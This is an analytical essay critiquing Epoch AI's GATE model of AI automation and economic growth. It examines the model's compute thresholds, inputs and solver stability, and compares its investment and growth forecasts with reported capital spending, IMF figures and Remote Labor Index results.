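Users set C₀ indirectly through the FLOP gap, which is a percentage of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10^25 FLOP) and T. With T at 10^36.5, that distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude. The default FLOP gap is 55% of it, which puts C₀ 5.9 orders of magnitude below T, at 10^30.6. Above C₀, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points to f.

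Extra inference lets automation start to spread earlier because, by default, it can make up for a training run that is 10^2.5 (about 300) times too small. Automation therefore starts to spread once the largest run reaches about 10^28 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest values of T that Epoch AI considers. These results come from putting Epoch AI's settings into the formula, and Epoch AI doesn't publish them.

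| T | C₀ | Training run at which automation starts to spread | Percentage points per tenfold increase | Training run for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 10^26.5 | 22 | 10^30.5 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 15 | 10^34.0 |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 10^30.1 | 11 | 10^38.5 |

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so newer models may have used more. Its training compute is already past the starting point for the lowest T, but less than a twentieth of the default starting point. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, and algorithms improve by GATE's default 70% a year, the largest run would reach the default starting point about eighteen months after Grok 4. Full automation would come about eight years after Grok 4 with the default T, four years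 after with the lowest, and thirteen years after with the highest.

So eight orders of magnitude of uncertainty about T amount to just nine years of uncertainty, but only if compute keeps growing on trend. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

### Where the threshold comes from

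The default T comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. These comparisons produce very different estimates. Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, roughly three trillion times less than the default T.

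Epoch AI defends this style of reasoning by citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the brain's visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close that gap around 2016, which is roughly when machine vision became impressive. But this is a single success, in perception, and Epoch AI chose it after the outcome was known.

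Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that almost nothing about one can be inferred from the other. In 2022 Cotra moved the forecast's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because AI that mainly writes code might be transformative and need less training.

GATE also uses Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for AI that transforms the economy as its estimate for AI that can do every task. AI could transform the economy without being able to do every task, so T may be too low. T may also be too high, because Cotra assumed the algorithms of 2020, while GATE counts effective compute relative to 2025. Adjusting for five years of progress at GATE's own rate of 70% a year would make T about 14 times smaller. Epoch AI doesn't describe an adjustment for either difference.

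The FLOP gap has even less support. Epoch AI reasons that other researchers expect AI to become able to automate a substantial share of work within a decade, and that a decade of growth would bring training compute to about 10^30.5 FLOP, so it puts the start of further automation there. But this overlooks the inference allowance, which lets the simulated AI reach that starting point with a training run of 10^28 FLOP, only about halfway through the decade's growth. The reasoning also assumes that compute grows by five orders of magnitude in a decade, whereas fivefold growth a year gives seven. At that rate, the same argument would give a FLOP gap of 35%, which is below the lowest value Epoch AI considers plausible.

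In Epoch AI's experience, the settings that most affect GATE's results include T, the FLOP gap, and the returns to research on chips and algorithms.

### One number for all progress in AI

There is a good case for building a model around compute, because researchers can predict a language model's performance remarkably well from the compute and data that go into it. But the performance they predict is something like how well the model guesses the next word, while GATE requires an estimate of the share of the world's work that AI can do. Epoch AI chose its formula for that share because it was simple.

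GATE leaves out training data. Developers may run short of public text to train on, and Epoch AI accepts that the model could therefore predict automation sooner than it will happen. The problem may be worst for tasks that involve handling objects or running experiments, where each new example takes time and money.

Very large training runs may also hit a technical limit, because some training steps must happen one after another and more chips don't speed them up. Epoch AI cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. By default, full automation takes a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP. Even if algorithms reached their default ceiling of 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency, that run would require 10^30 actual FLOP, near the top of the range. With T at 10^41, it would require more than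 10^34.

Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for existing abilities or make new abilities possible. For example, training a small model to imitate a large one saves compute without adding to what AI can do. The evidence on algorithmic progress mostly concerns the first kind, since it measures how quickly the compute needed for a fixed test score falls. GATE treats all such savings as extra training compute, so they also bring new tasks within reach. As a result, automation could arrive too early in the model. It could also arrive too late if a new design makes new tasks possible while saving little compute on old ones.

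GATE's assumptions about inference are just as rough. Epoch AI estimated the computing power a digital worker needs for the easiest task from early software for reading printed characters, and for the hardest task from an estimate of the brain's computing power. It then drew a straight line between the two on a logarithmic scale. This makes early digital workers very cheap. With 2025 chips, the hardware for one worker on the first newly automated tasks would cost about $800, even with the maximum amount of extra inference.

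In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub questions GATE's assumption that more training makes hard tasks cheaper to run, since companies generally charge the most per word for their largest models. Golub wonders whether large models need fewer words to solve a problem, or whether the high prices pay back the cost of training, and asks for an explicit argument. The GATE paper gives part of an answer, which is that developers can spend extra training compute on a smaller model that is then cheap to run. But it doesn't show that this would work across the whole economy. If this approach doesn't work that widely, digital workers will cost more than in GATE, and there will be fewer of them.

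### Other uncertain inputs

GATE's default substitution parameter, ρ, is a midpoint between two very different values. Epoch AI took published estimates of the elasticity of substitution ranging from 0.45 to 0.87, converted the two endpoints to ρ, and averaged them. The endpoints convert to −1.22 and −0.15, which average −0.69, though Epoch AI gives −0.65. That error is minor, but results vary widely across the range. If AI labour is unlimited on 30% of tasks and displaced workers can move to the others, combined labour rises 1.9-fold when ρ is −1.22 and about 16-fold when it is −0.15.

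Epoch AI also had to choose among conflicting estimates of how much more efficient algorithms could become. A calculation about image recognition suggests a factor of 10^10, and a comparison with the brain suggests 10^12. Algorithms have improved by a factor of about 10^4 since 2014, and Epoch AI expects the same gain again, so it set GATE's default limit at 10^4. This is the lowest of the three estimates, and so the least favourable to an acceleration in automated research.

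The paper's tables and text give different values for several defaults. The FLOP gap is 55% in one place and 52% in another, initial spending on software research is $5 billion or $10 billion, and gross world product is $110 trillion or $105 trillion. Using 52% instead of 55% would double the size of the training run at which automation starts to spread. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about T, but the paper doesn't make clear which values produced the published results.

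### Problems with the solver

Even with perfect inputs, GATE could give wrong answers. The planner has five free choices a year and the optimisation usually covers 160 years, so the optimiser has to find 800 numbers at once. Gradient descent can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better. The published paper still contains a drafting note suggesting that the team describe anything it did to avoid this.

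Epoch AI built two checks into the software. One solves the model again using a much simpler plan, which keeps the same decisions throughout each phase of automation. If the simple plan does better, the main solution must be wrong. The other check changes how the model values very high consumption, where extra consumption adds so little benefit that it barely guides the optimiser. These checks can expose a bad solution, but passing them doesn't prove that a solution is the best one.

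Epoch AI also warns that extreme values of ρ, η or the FLOP gap can make the optimiser fail. This can make the economists' objections hard to test, because a very strong bottleneck is one of the settings that can cause the failure.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member describes the solver as a "clunky variant of gradient descent" and writes that the add-ons can make the simulation "especially unstable". Potlogea and Ho's main reply to the economists comes from a simulation with all three add-ons on, so it relies on the solver when the solver is least dependable. An independent rebuild of GATE would help test these results. The staff member asked the coding agent Claude Code to build one from the paper and website, but the rebuild's growth figures were far lower than the official ones. The staff member blamed the rebuild, probably rightly, since it also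 lacked some features.

### Investment and growth since 2025

Epoch AI reported at launch that GATE puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI starting in 2025, and called this unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho gave the ideal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product.

Actual spending was far lower. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That implies about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly $460 billion at an annual rate. GATE's figure is about 55 times as large. Not all of this money went to AI, and other companies invest too, but even if all the others together spent twice as much as these four, GATE's figure would still be about 18 times the total. *AI spending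 surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the four companies' 2026 spending at more than $720 billion, which is nearly three times the level of two years earlier but still less than 1% of gross world product.

Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap with add-ons. The research wedge barely changed the initial investment, and adding investor uncertainty lowered it only to about 15% of gross world product. They conclude that firms' inability to capture all the benefits of their research isn't the full explanation. But the wedge is a weak test of this. A wedge of 10 divides research spending by ten before it enters the research equation, but the exponent on spending there is only 0.14, so research looks just 28% less effective than it is. The wedge also doesn't affect spending on chips. The formula printed in the paper omits a factor, and as written it would make an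 extra dollar of research look seven times more effective.

The starting stock of chips may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI cites estimates that the world's AI hardware could perform 10^29 or 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year, but starts the simulation with 10^28 because not all of it would be available. The starting stock costs $10 billion at GATE's default price, while Epoch AI estimates that companies invested $200 billion in compute in 2024. GATE's formula adds a surcharge for rapid expansion, so adding five times the starting stock in a year would cost about $18 trillion, although the basic price of those chips is $50 billion. If the planner spends most of its first-year budget on chips, nearly all of that money goes to the surcharge.

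Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons why real investors spend less, including fear of regulation or heavy taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and a habit of following the crowd. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still take the result as some evidence of underinvestment, to be weighed against the harm AI could do.

The record since then supports a mild version of this view. Companies have raised their spending quickly, so they seem to have decided that the 2024 level was too low. But the model's own errors better explain most of the 55-fold gap. GATE assumes a planner who knows that full automation is coming, can use AI as soon as it works, and never has to build a robot. These assumptions make early spending look more profitable than it is. Real companies also can't always spend as much as they want. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut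 its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

World growth shows no sign of GATE's surge either. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the International Monetary Fund's growth figures as 3.5% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the Fund's forecast for 2027 as 3.4%, compared with GATE's 23%.

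GATE's growth forecast for 2027 depends on trillions of dollars of investment that nobody made, so its failure is not independent of the failed investment forecast. A fairer test would give the model the actual investment and see what growth it predicts. Under the default formula, a training run the size of Grok 4 leaves the automated share at 10%, so GATE would probably predict fairly ordinary growth for 2026 as well. The record therefore counts heavily against the model's account of investment but provides little evidence about how automation affects output.

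### Evidence from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence on the automation formula itself. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

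That rise is hard to reconcile with GATE's defaults. Under the default formula, no further automation happens until a training run reaches 10^28 FLOP, and from there a gain of 39 percentage points would take about 360 times as much effective compute. On the trend described above, effective compute grew only about tenfold between the two results. Automation of this kind of work seems to have started earlier or to be going faster than the formula predicts, which would be consistent with a lower T.

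However, the index covers only remote freelance projects, which may be similar enough in difficulty that AI learns to do many of them at about the same time. If non-physical jobs make up a quarter of all work, as Benzell supposed, doing 41% of them would be only about 10% of all work. Success on a test also may not carry over to ordinary jobs. Epoch AI points out that AI has matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks, while its effects on the economy have remained muted. The index also can't show whether more compute would eventually automate mining or cleaning, as GATE assumes.
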